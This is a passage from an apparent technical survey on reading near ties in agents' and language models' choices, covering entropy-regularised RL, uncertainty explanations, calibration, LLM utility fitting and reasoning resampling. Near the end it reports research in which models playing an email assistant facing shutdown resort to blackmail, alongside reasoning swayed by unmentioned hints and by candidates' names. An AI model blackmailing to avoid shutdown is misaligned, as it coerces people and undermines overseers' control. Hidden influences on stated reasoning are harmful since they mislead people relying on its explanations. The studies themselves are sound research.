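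At 57/43, the first choice looks like a near tie, so it would count as unimportant under the low-entropy rule. Using action values does not help if they include the entropy bonus, as SAC's do. The highest value is then only 0.15 above the average, and it belongs to the wrong action. The difference is 0.99 if the values are computed from reward alone, with competent play in the good state.

When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, its policy centred on the wrong half of the range, while PPO learned the correct one. More training would not fix this, because the bad choice is optimal under SAC's objective. They also prove that, for problems with continuous actions, adding states after any chosen state can make the best entropy-seeking policy there match any distribution, without changing the policy that earns the most reward.

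The effect also appeared in more realistic tasks, where SAC did worse than PPO at controlling a fast car, a four-rotor drone and a four-legged robot. In one state where the car was about to leave its path, SAC's values were higher for steering further away, but values learned from the same experience without the entropy bonus were higher for steering back. When the researchers had the agent use the values learned without the bonus wherever the two sets differed greatly, it controlled the car and drone better. Anyone choosing critical states for a summary could make the same comparison to find states that the entropy bonus has made look unimportant.

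An entropy bonus can also help. SAC outperformed PPO in three other tasks, including one where PPO got stuck in front of a wall while SAC explored enough to find a way past it. Someone summarizing an entropy-seeking agent can treat its randomness as evidence that a choice is unimportant, but that evidence is weaker where success requires precise actions later.

### Showing the alternatives

A summary can show where an agent's routes split without relying on action values. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) group states that the agent is likely to move between, then pick out the states that many of its likely routes to other groups pass through. In a grid of four rooms, the method marks the doorways, so viewers can see both ways out of a room, and gives the doorway it ranks first a larger marker. The researchers argue that an agent does not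 necessarily aim for states with large value differences.

In a user study, 32 people had to decide whether a Pac-Man agent was trying to eat food or hunt the ghost. They did better with the paper's explanations than with a visual version of VIPER's decision trees. The study did not include value-based clips, so it doesn't show which kind of summary describes near-tied states better.

Showing what each action's value consists of can also make a near tie informative. Suppose going left is worth 10 (9 from food and 1 from ghosts) and going right is worth 9.9 (1 from food and 8.9 from ghosts). The totals are nearly tied, but the agent is choosing between two different goals. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines highlights with this kind of breakdown.

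Written summaries can cover far more states than a few clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) converts 50 episodes of play into text and uses a language model to describe the agent's behaviour. In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS videos for understanding the agent, but the text did not make people significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent. Some liked that the text gave reasons for the agent's movements, including turns that had looked random in the video. These reasons could mislead readers if the turns were random draws between nearly tied actions.

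One agent in the study chose uniformly at random among all its actions, so they were exactly tied in probability in every state. A language model summarised the agent's behaviour from a record of only its observations, sampled actions and rewards. According to the researchers' digest of that summary, the agent behaved without structure and often repeated unnecessary actions, such as picking up keys and dropping them again. This description is correct, but including the action probabilities in the record would have shown directly that the agent favoured no action in any state.

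## Tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper agents that explain how certain they are

Action probabilities can show that an agent favours no action in a state, but they don't show whether it is uncertain in other ways. For example, an agent may choose at random between two actions whose outcomes it can predict fully, or almost always choose the same action without being able to predict its outcome.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

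People use the word "uncertainty" for at least four things:

- Spread of the action probabilities, which entropy measures.
- Randomness of the outcome: the same action in the same state can earn different rewards.
- Missing information about the state: the reward depends on something the agent can't observe.
- Doubt about the value estimates: the agent has too little experience to know what an action is worth on average.

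Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. It has opened each one thousands of times, and both always give a reward of 1. If it opens each with probability 0.5, its entropy is the maximum for two actions, but it is not uncertain in any of the other ways.

Now suppose the agent can open a box or walk away with nothing. The box contains a card the agent can't see, equally likely to be red or black. A red card pays 10, and a black card pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. Opening the box can't pay less than walking away, so the agent opens it with probability 0.99, and the entropy of its action probabilities is only 0.06 nats. But the payment has a standard deviation of 4.3, and the agent has opened only four such boxes, so its estimate of the average payment has a standard error of about 2.2.

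The variance of the payment has two parts. The box pays 10 on average with a red card and 5 with a black one, and the variance between these averages is 6.25. Once the colour is known, the remaining variance is 0 with red and 25 with black, or 12.5 on average. The total is 18.75, of which a third comes from the hidden card and two thirds from chance. The agent's uncertainty about its estimate is separate, and would shrink if it opened more boxes.

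### Explaining the variance of the return

Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026) use a split of this kind in *EXPOSURE* to explain agents that play tic-tac-toe and four-by-four Minesweeper with three mines. They point out that two actions can have the same expected return even though one is risky and the other guarantees success. The two would appear tied in an explanation based only on expected return.

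The agents' explanations use Shapley values, which require a prediction for every combination of visible squares. Researchers usually train a separate network to make these predictions, so the explanations describe that network rather than the agent. EXPOSURE instead uses the same network to play and to explain. During training, the program hides random sets of squares. One part of the network turns the visible squares into a belief about the board, and learns to make this belief resemble the one it would form from the full board. Another part uses the belief to predict the mean and variance of each action's return, and a third fills in the hidden squares.

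To explain a move, the program hides every possible combination of squares and estimates three quantities:

- Observational uncertainty is the variance in expected return across the plausible ways of filling in the hidden squares.
- Inherent uncertainty is the average variance that would remain if the agent saw the full board, for example because its opponent moves at random.
- Belief uncertainty is the entropy of the agent's belief about the hidden squares, including differences that would not affect the return.

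A square's Shapley value is the average amount by which seeing it reduces one of these quantities. If the card in the box were a feature, revealing a black card would remove the observational uncertainty of 6.25 but raise the inherent uncertainty from 12.5 to 25. Its Shapley values would be +6.25 and −12.5, so seeing the card would leave the agent less certain overall. In one tic-tac-toe position, a weak move by the opponent reduced the inherent uncertainty the most, while a mark on the bottom edge increased the observational uncertainty because it made a draw more likely.

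The names of the first two quantities can be misleading. In tic-tac-toe, the agent sees the whole board, so observational uncertainty comes only from squares that the program hides to produce the explanation. In Minesweeper, the agent can't observe the mines, so uncertainty about their positions counts as inherent, along with any randomness in the game. Likewise, if the agent never sees the card in the box, all 18.75 of the variance is inherent. EXPOSURE therefore separates the uncertainty that observable features can resolve from all the rest, which can include both missing information and chance.

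Both games are small enough for Farhadyar and colleagues to compute exact Shapley values for comparison. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and exact values for tic-tac-toe, where 1 means both put the squares in the same order. The strong opponent plays perfectly except for occasional random moves.

| Quantity explained | Random opponent: EXPOSURE | Random opponent: best alternative | Strong opponent: EXPOSURE | Strong opponent: best alternative |
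|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Observational uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Inherent uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Belief uncertainty | 0.76 | – | 0.56 | – |

In Minesweeper, the correlations were 0.80 for expected return, 0.82 for inherent uncertainty and 0.59 for belief uncertainty. The agent won 75.5 per cent of its games. An alternative that learned from masked boards without forming a belief won 49.5 per cent, and optimal play won 87.9 per cent.

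EXPOSURE was the most accurate method throughout, but a correlation of 0.42 still leaves many squares in the wrong order. The "exact" values for return and its variance come from each agent's own predictions for full boards, so the comparison tests whether the explanations correctly describe the network, which may itself be wrong about the game.

Farhadyar and colleagues acknowledge that agreement in rank does not show that the predicted variances and beliefs are calibrated. If the network doubled every variance, the ranks would stay the same. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes a more direct test for a learned model of a game. The test matches each outcome the model predicts to the nearest real one, adds up the predicted probabilities for each real outcome and compares these sums with the true probabilities. If two outcomes are equally likely and the model gives them 0.6 and 0.3, the errors are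 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.3. The model has assigned its remaining 0.1 of probability to outcomes that can't happen.

The researchers also say that their method does not cover the agent's uncertainty about its own model. For the agent with the box, the method could explain the predicted variance but would not show that the prediction is based on four examples. It also does not explain the spread of action probabilities, because the agents always take the action with the highest expected return.

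### What calibration could mean for a policy

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. To apply this to a policy, we have to decide what its probabilities are forecasts of. If the ladder agent gives climbing a probability of 0.27, that could be a forecast of how often it climbs. An agent that samples its actions is automatically calibrated in this sense, but a greedy agent is not, because it climbs every time.

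The number could also be the chance that climbing is the best action, given what the agent knows. Or it could indicate how much climbing is worth compared with the alternatives, on a scale set by the temperature. The word "calibration" fits this last reading poorly, because a difference in value is not an event that happens 27 per cent of the time.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives a problem in which the last two readings conflict. One action gives a reward of 1. A second gives either 2 or −2, and the agent doesn't know which but considers them equally likely. The remaining actions give slightly less than 1. The table shows two policies for a version with ten actions. One matches each action's probability to its chance of being best, and the other is a softmax of the expected rewards at temperature 1.

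| Action | Reward | Expected reward | Chance of being best | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 2 or −2 | 0 | 50% | 4.0% |
| Each of 3 to 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0% | 10.7% |

The softmax policy gives action 1 and actions 3 to 10 nearly equal probabilities, which correctly reflects the gap of 0.01 between their values. Yet 85 per cent of the time it chooses actions that can't be the best. The other policy gives actions 1 and 2 exactly equal probabilities, although their expected rewards differ by 1.

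Roboticists use "calibration" in other ways too. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls a robot calibrated if it succeeds in 80 per cent of the trials where it reports 80 per cent confidence. By that standard, the ladder agent should report about 90 per cent confidence whichever action it takes, even though no action has a probability above 0.27. *Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies* (2024) compares action probabilities with the chance of correctly imitating an expert, and adjusts the temperature to fit new demonstrations. If experts go left and right equally often, a policy calibrated this way gives the two actions nearly equal probabilities, even if one is better than the other.

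### Which training methods support which meaning

Thompson sampling chooses each action with probability equal to its chance of being best. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible worlds, draws one world from it and takes the best action for that world. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) notes that people also call this method probability matching.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains the method with machines that pay 1 or nothing at unknown rates. Suppose an agent initially considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. It has won two of three plays on machine A and has never tried machine B. Its distribution for A's rate is then Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6. B's rate is still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it is below A's rate is also 0.6, and the agent plays A 60 per cent of the time.

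This 60/40 split comes from a lack of evidence. If the true rates were 0.51 and 0.50, the agent would need about 20,000 plays of each machine for the difference to reach two standard errors. It would then choose the better machine about 98 per cent of the time, although the value gap would still be only 0.01. A near tie under Thompson sampling therefore means that the agent has too little evidence to rank the actions, and the difference between them may be large or small.

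For problems with many states, *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines exactly one best action in each state and breaks ties arbitrarily. At the ladder, this definition could therefore give all the probability to walking right and none to jumping right, even though the two have the same effect.

The other complication is that a Thompson sampling agent draws a whole policy at the start of an episode and keeps to it. Tarbouriech and colleagues illustrate why with a chain of states that leads to a reward of either +1 or −1. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent can leave at any time. If the chain has ten states and the agent makes a new 50/50 choice between leaving and continuing at each of the first nine, it reaches the end once in 512 episodes on average. A Thompson sampling agent either leaves immediately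 or goes all the way, so it needs two episodes on average. Someone watching a single episode would see no indecision, because the 50/50 split appears only across episodes.

Under the conditions given earlier, the action probabilities of an agent trained with entropy regularisation can be read as differences in value between actions. Some researchers describe this kind of learning as inference about which actions are optimal. O'Donoghue and colleagues object that these probabilities are generally not closely related to the chance that an action is best, because they don't account for the agent's uncertainty about its value estimates.

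PPO guarantees neither reading. Even simpler policy-gradient methods can have misleading probabilities for a long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. The paper started one learner with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and it came close to the best policy within 100 updates. Another learner, which started with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, first moved towards a worse action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape. (PPO can produce calibrated forecasts if the action is itself a stated probability, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found, but that is a different use of the method.)

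### Testing a policy with rollouts

Researchers who can save and restore an agent's environment can test whether the agent's action probabilities match the chance that an action is best. They would collect states from the agent's own play and merge equivalent actions in each. For every action, they would run many rollouts, forcing the action from a copy of the state and letting the agent play to the end. They would then average each action's returns and group the states by the probability of the agent's most likely action. If that probability is about 0.55 in a group of 1,000 states, the most likely action should have the highest average return in about 550 of them.

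This test needs many rollouts when two actions are nearly tied. At the ladder, going right leads to the exit with probability 0.92 and climbing with probability 0.90. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 1,600 rollouts of each action. With only 256 rollouts of each, climbing would appear better about 21 per cent of the time.

Exact ties can also make a policy look better calibrated than it is. If two actions have the same value, noise in the rollouts determines which one ranks first, so each ranks first half the time. A policy that gives each action a 50 per cent probability then appears perfectly calibrated, although neither is better. The researchers should therefore separately count the states where the rollouts can't show which action is better, and report the size of the value gap in the others.

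The results also depend on how well the agent plays after the forced action. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) used rollouts to score 102 actions by a language model that repairs computer networks. Seventy-five actions scored zero, including all 19 harmful ones. In 85 of the 102 states, the model never went on to repair the network, so a harmful action could not lower its success rate. A tie in rollouts can therefore mean that the agent would fail either way, even if the choice would affect a more capable agent's success.

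Cutting rollouts short and using the agent's own value estimate for the rest would save time, but the test should be independent of those estimates. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) warns of a similar problem in backgammon, where one of the networks being tested had also generated the data used to grade the players.

### What tests of value estimates have found

*VinePPO* (2024) ran a closely related test on language models that solve maths problems, treating each step of reasoning as an action. It compared the estimates of PPO's value network, which predicts the chance of reaching a correct answer, with the results of 256 rollouts from each step. The network did well on a standard measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns, but for most of training it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

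These findings are compatible because most of the variance can come from differences between problems. Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 0.4 between problems and 0.15 between next steps in the same problem. A network that predicted only each problem's average success rate would explain about 88 per cent of the variance but rank the steps within a problem no better than chance. Noise in the 256 rollouts can't explain most of the failure, because the paper's own method identified the best step with high accuracy using values estimated from a few rollouts.

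In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) found a similar weakness in a trading game with a known solution. An agent that trades at the wrong speed loses an amount proportional to the square of its error, so speeds close to the best one are nearly tied. PPO's value networks did not reliably rank nearby speeds. An explainer therefore should not use a PPO agent's value network to decide which of several nearly tied actions is better.

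Search can correct some of these errors. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) tested the value networks of a Pokémon-playing agent on 33 late positions whose values were known to lie within certain limits. The worst-calibrated network's estimates fell outside those limits in 79 per cent of the positions. When the agent searched ahead from the same positions, its estimates fell within the limits whichever network it used.

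Another approach is to correct the value estimates after training. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) group states by predicted value. In each group, they compare the prediction with the average of the next reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. They call agreement between the two a minimal requirement, because errors can cancel within a group. For example, a network that predicts 5 for two states worth 4 and 6 may pass. On data from a simulated hopping robot, their correction reduced the calibration error by 21 per cent but left the average squared error almost unchanged.

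This correction can't settle a near tie, because it depends only on the original prediction. One version replaces all predictions within a certain range by a single number. If it were applied to action values of 5.01 and 5.00, both would probably fall in the same range and become exactly tied. The correction would then improve calibration on average but lose the ranking of the two actions.

### Showing confidence to users

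Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, offer developers a set of scores that describe an agent at each moment. For agents with a fixed list of K actions, one of them is

confidence = 1 − 2H / ln K

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities. The score runs from −1 for equal probabilities to 1 for a certain choice. The ladder agent scores −0.997, or −0.89 after merging the two rightward moves. Separate scores cover the randomness of outcomes and the agent's familiarity with a situation, which *IxDRL* measures by how closely several learned models agree about what will happen next. These scores keep apart three kinds of uncertainty that a single number would combine.

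Calling low entropy "confidence" can mislead. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using the score to find moments when an agent should ask for help or needs more training. Their hopping robot had an average confidence of −0.8 by a similar formula for continuous actions, yet it performed very well and was highly familiar with the situations it met. Its confidence was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect, so help would be useless. The robot also learned with SAC, which rewards entropy. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) lists a target entropy among SAC's settings, so a low average score may partly reflect the target that the developers chose.

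For agents without action values, *IxDRL* also calculates a riskiness score from the difference between the two highest action probabilities. Like the action gap, this score can miss a disastrous third action.

*IxDRL* includes no user study, but the earlier *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tested related ideas with 77 people who watched clips of three Frogger agents. Some clips showed states where an agent had spread its choices widely, which the paper interprets as uncertainty about what to do. People who saw only these clips underrated the best agent. Their judgements of how much help it needed differed from its actual performance by 0.37, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The difference was 0.41 for people who saw only moments when the agent was certain, and 0.04 for people who saw a mixture of both. However, people compared the levels that the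 three agents could reach more accurately when they saw only uncertain moments than when they saw the mixture.

The clips may not have shown real near ties. The program measured the spread of each agent's choices over both training and testing, so a state could count as uncertain because the agent had explored many actions there early on, even though the agents were playing greedily by the time the researchers recorded the clips. Viewers also weren't told why the program had selected each clip, and Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding short descriptions. For a near tie, the description could say whether the actions lead to the same result, whether the agent lacks evidence about which is better, or whether the agent earned rewards in training for varying its choices.

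## Language models asked to choose between two options

Unlike the agents in the earlier sections, which choose from a short list of actions, a language model chooses from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, the network gives every token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. But someone who asks a model to choose between two options cares about which option it chooses, and the model can express the same option in many different tokens.

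### From tokens to choices

Suppose a user asks a model whether to fly or take the train. The table shows the possible first tokens of the reply.

| First token | Probability | Chance that the full reply recommends the train |
|---|---|---|
| "Fly" | 0.30 | 0 |
| "Train" | 0.25 | 1 |
| "Take" | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0.9 |

Under sampled play, the model recommends the train with probability 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.63. Under greedy play, which language-model researchers call greedy decoding, it outputs "Fly". As with the Miner agents, greedy play misses the more probable behaviour because that behaviour's probability is split among several names.

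Researchers often avoid this problem by telling the model to reply with only "A" or "B", so that the choice is a single token. They then need to know how often the model complies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures this with a completeness index, the probability that the reply is one of the options offered.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of an option is then an average over all the chains of reasoning the model might write:

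P(option) = Σ P(chain) · P(option | chain)

If half the chains of thought argue for the train and half for flying, and the answer follows the argument 99 per cent of the time, the model chooses each option about half the time. Yet within each run, the answer that the chain argues for has a probability of about 0.99. An observer who looked only at the answer token would see a firm preference for the train in some runs and for flying in others.

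### Answering "A" in both orders

Suppose a researcher offers a model tea as option A and coffee as option B, and the model answers "A" 55 per cent of the time. When the researcher swaps the drinks, the model answers "A" just as often. It therefore chooses tea 55 per cent of the time in the first order and 45 per cent in the second, which averages to 50 per cent. The model favours the first position, or perhaps the letter A, but neither drink. If the researcher had tested only the first order, they would have wrongly concluded that the model slightly prefers tea.

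A researcher who can't read the probabilities from the logits needs 400 answers to distinguish 55 per cent from 50 at two standard errors. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* requires two labels for the same alternative to have the same probability, which can be checked directly. If a researcher offers tea as both A and B, any departure from 50/50 must come from the labels or their positions.

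Averaging the choice probabilities over both orders cancels the position effect when the model is exactly indifferent, but it can also hide a real preference. Suppose a preference for tea adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, while a bias toward answering "A" adds 5 to the log-odds of that letter. The model then chooses tea 99.8 per cent of the time when tea is listed first, as "A", and 1.8 per cent when it is listed second. The average is 50.8 per cent, but without the bias the model would choose tea 73 per cent of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover the preference.

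Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, interpret a model's answering "A" regardless of the order of the options as its way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead favoured "B" in close comparisons.

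The example shows that GPT-4o departs from its habit when one option is clearly better. It does not show that GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000 in the strict sense, which would require $3,001 to be enough to decide the choice. A model that valued the car at $2,000 or $6,000 could have given the same answers if its habit was strong enough to override its preference at $3,000.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

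Mazeika and colleagues used such questions to test whether language models have consistent values. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and generally sampled ten answers per order at temperature 1. With 20 answers, the standard error for a single near-tied pair is about 11 percentage points, so the method relies on combining many pairs.

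To combine them, the researchers fitted a random-utility model, in which the value of an outcome varies randomly from one choice to the next. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose x and y have average utilities of 0.4 and 0.2. If both variances are 0.5, the square root is 1 and the probability is Φ(0.2), or 58 per cent. If both are 0.02, the square root is 0.2 and the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. The variances play much the same part as the temperature in a softmax policy, so a 58/42 split does not by itself show how far apart the utilities are.

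The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Their utility for a lottery was close to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

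Their most striking result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated this exchange rate by fitting a curve, a · ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. For example, if a is 0.1 and Δb is 0.23, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about 10. But if each option's utility has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose the favoured country only 59 per cent of the time for equal numbers of lives. A tenfold exchange rate can therefore come from a near tie if the model's choices barely respond to the number of lives.

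### When "no preference" is an allowed answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, testing every pair of 11 countries three times in both directions. Its answers favored lives in some countries over lives in others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included one. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how researchers ask the question.

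GPT-4o does not express the preference when it can give a neutral answer, but its forced answers were not pure noise, because the four-point scale again produced a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny the preference if asked directly. A weak leaning that matters only when the model has to choose would explain both results, as would training that taught it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available.

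The two papers' findings also differ on how stable the answers are. Khan and colleagues tested five models on survey questions and found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between national populations. When they had models compare cover letters written to express opposite cultural values, asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions, put unrelated software code before them or changed the labels.

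These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate clear preferences from near ties. A correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid strike, which a model ranks the same way however the question is worded. Many near ties could reverse without lowering the correlation much. Mazeika and colleagues' prompt also asks for only a letter, so the utilities they estimate describe how a model chooses without written reasoning.

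Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how allowing neutral answers affected 24 models. They asked each model to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, by comparing them in the abstract, and then inferred a second ranking from its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. In the abstract comparisons, models that could answer "equal preference" or "depends" did so 48 to 100 per cent of the time.

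Leaving out these neutral answers made the abstract ranking better at predicting forced choices in the dilemmas, apparently because forced answers to close comparisons had been adding noise. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained. Neutral answers are therefore useful data about near ties, but a ranking that excludes them may be based on very few choices.

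Even clear preferences may not carry over to other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models, and the fits predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that if a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

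Judges who did not see the promised outcome chose the work written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could have done better. The outcomes came from opposite ends of the ranking, so near ties can't explain the null result. A forced-choice utility predicts other forced choices well, but researchers need separate evidence before treating it as a motive.

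### One ranking or several

A model's choice may vary between runs because of noise around a single ranking, or because the model follows different rankings on different occasions. For *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of items in four sets of 50. The questions were which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording, order and labels.

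The answers were more inconsistent than the single-ranking model allowed. For example, gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. If a model follows A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time each, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. A mixture can also produce near ties. If a model follows a ranking half the time and its exact reverse the other half, it chooses each option in a pair half the time, although each answer expresses a definite preference.

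In Chawla and colleagues' model, each choice starts with a random draw of one ranking. Within that ranking, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

where θ is an item's score and α is the share of choices that are coin tosses. With α at 0.2 and a score difference of 1, the probability is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.731, or 68 per cent. The mixture predicted held-out pairs as well as single-ranking models or better in most cases, with the largest gains for the sacrifices and the half-lives.

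A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41 per cent, and 41st in its dominant ranking. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, so the model was inconsistent about a fact. For the sacrifices, the same model needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, while Gemma 4 31B needed one. The 4.9 figure is close to the researchers' limit of five, and in simulations the method recovered five rankings less reliably than four.

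Their test also doesn't rule out every explanation based on a single ranking. It assumes that noise affects every item equally. Under that assumption, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows the noise to differ between items. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 25. The model then chooses A over B almost always, but B over C only 54 per cent of the time and A over C only 58 per cent. However, unequal noise can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across items could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred.

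### Resampling the reasoning behind a decision

A language model that writes out its reasoning before choosing may produce a different chain of reasoning and the opposite choice on another run. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one sampled chain can't explain a decision, because the model defines a distribution over chains. Their method cuts a chain at a chosen sentence, has the model regenerate the rest many times, and measures how the outcomes change.

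The researchers applied the method to Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview a job candidate. They picked eight prompts from a larger set where the model's answer varied. It answered yes in 46.3 per cent of runs on average, so a typical decision was nearly tied. They generated 500 reasoning chains for each résumé under each of four names, then had the model continue once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and estimated how much the chance of a yes changed after each kind.

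Some of the sentences that pushed the model most strongly towards a no described the candidate as overqualified. Remarks about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often made a no more likely too. A rejected applicant who read one chain might see that the model had described them as overqualified. That reason could have affected the decision in that run, but in another run with the same résumé, the model might not mention it and might offer an interview. Other sentences only announced the result. After "Therefore, the answer is no", the answer was no 99 per cent of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

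The candidate's name also affected the reasoning, although models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason. Sentences that favoured one answer appeared at different rates for names typical of Black women and of White men. On average, these differences statistically accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. An explanation of a single rejection would need to describe the reasons in the chain of reasoning, how the name influenced which reasons came up, and the role of chance.

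Stated reasons can also have little effect on what a model does. In another experiment, four models played an email assistant that learns it will soon be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers took 20 chains of thought per model that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Models often repeat an idea after someone removes it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared.

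Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes only slightly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a two-way choice near 50/50, a divergence of 0.002 nats is a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues interpret the small effect of the self-preservation sentences as a lack of evidence that self-preservation drove the blackmail, and say that it does not settle what happens inside the models.

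The effect of changing a model's reasoning also depends on how researchers change it. Handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had little effect when inserted into a reasoning chain. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. Researchers who test only handwritten edits could therefore conclude that a reason is unimportant when the edit had little effect only because it was unnatural.

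Finally, a chain can be influenced throughout by something it never mentions. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of that answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they chose a chain that never mentioned the hint. They then copied longer and longer parts of the chain into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, so no single sentence accounted for the whole effect.

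### When rounding decides the next token

Greedy decoding often gives different text from one run to the next, even though it involves no random draw, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In a language model, such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

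In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified the main reason the order of addition changes on commercial servers. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how it divides up the sums. The same prompt can therefore receive slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

The lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two answers are compatible. The 992 to 8 split doesn't measure how strongly the model favoured "Queens", because it reflects how often the server's load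 changed which token ranked first.

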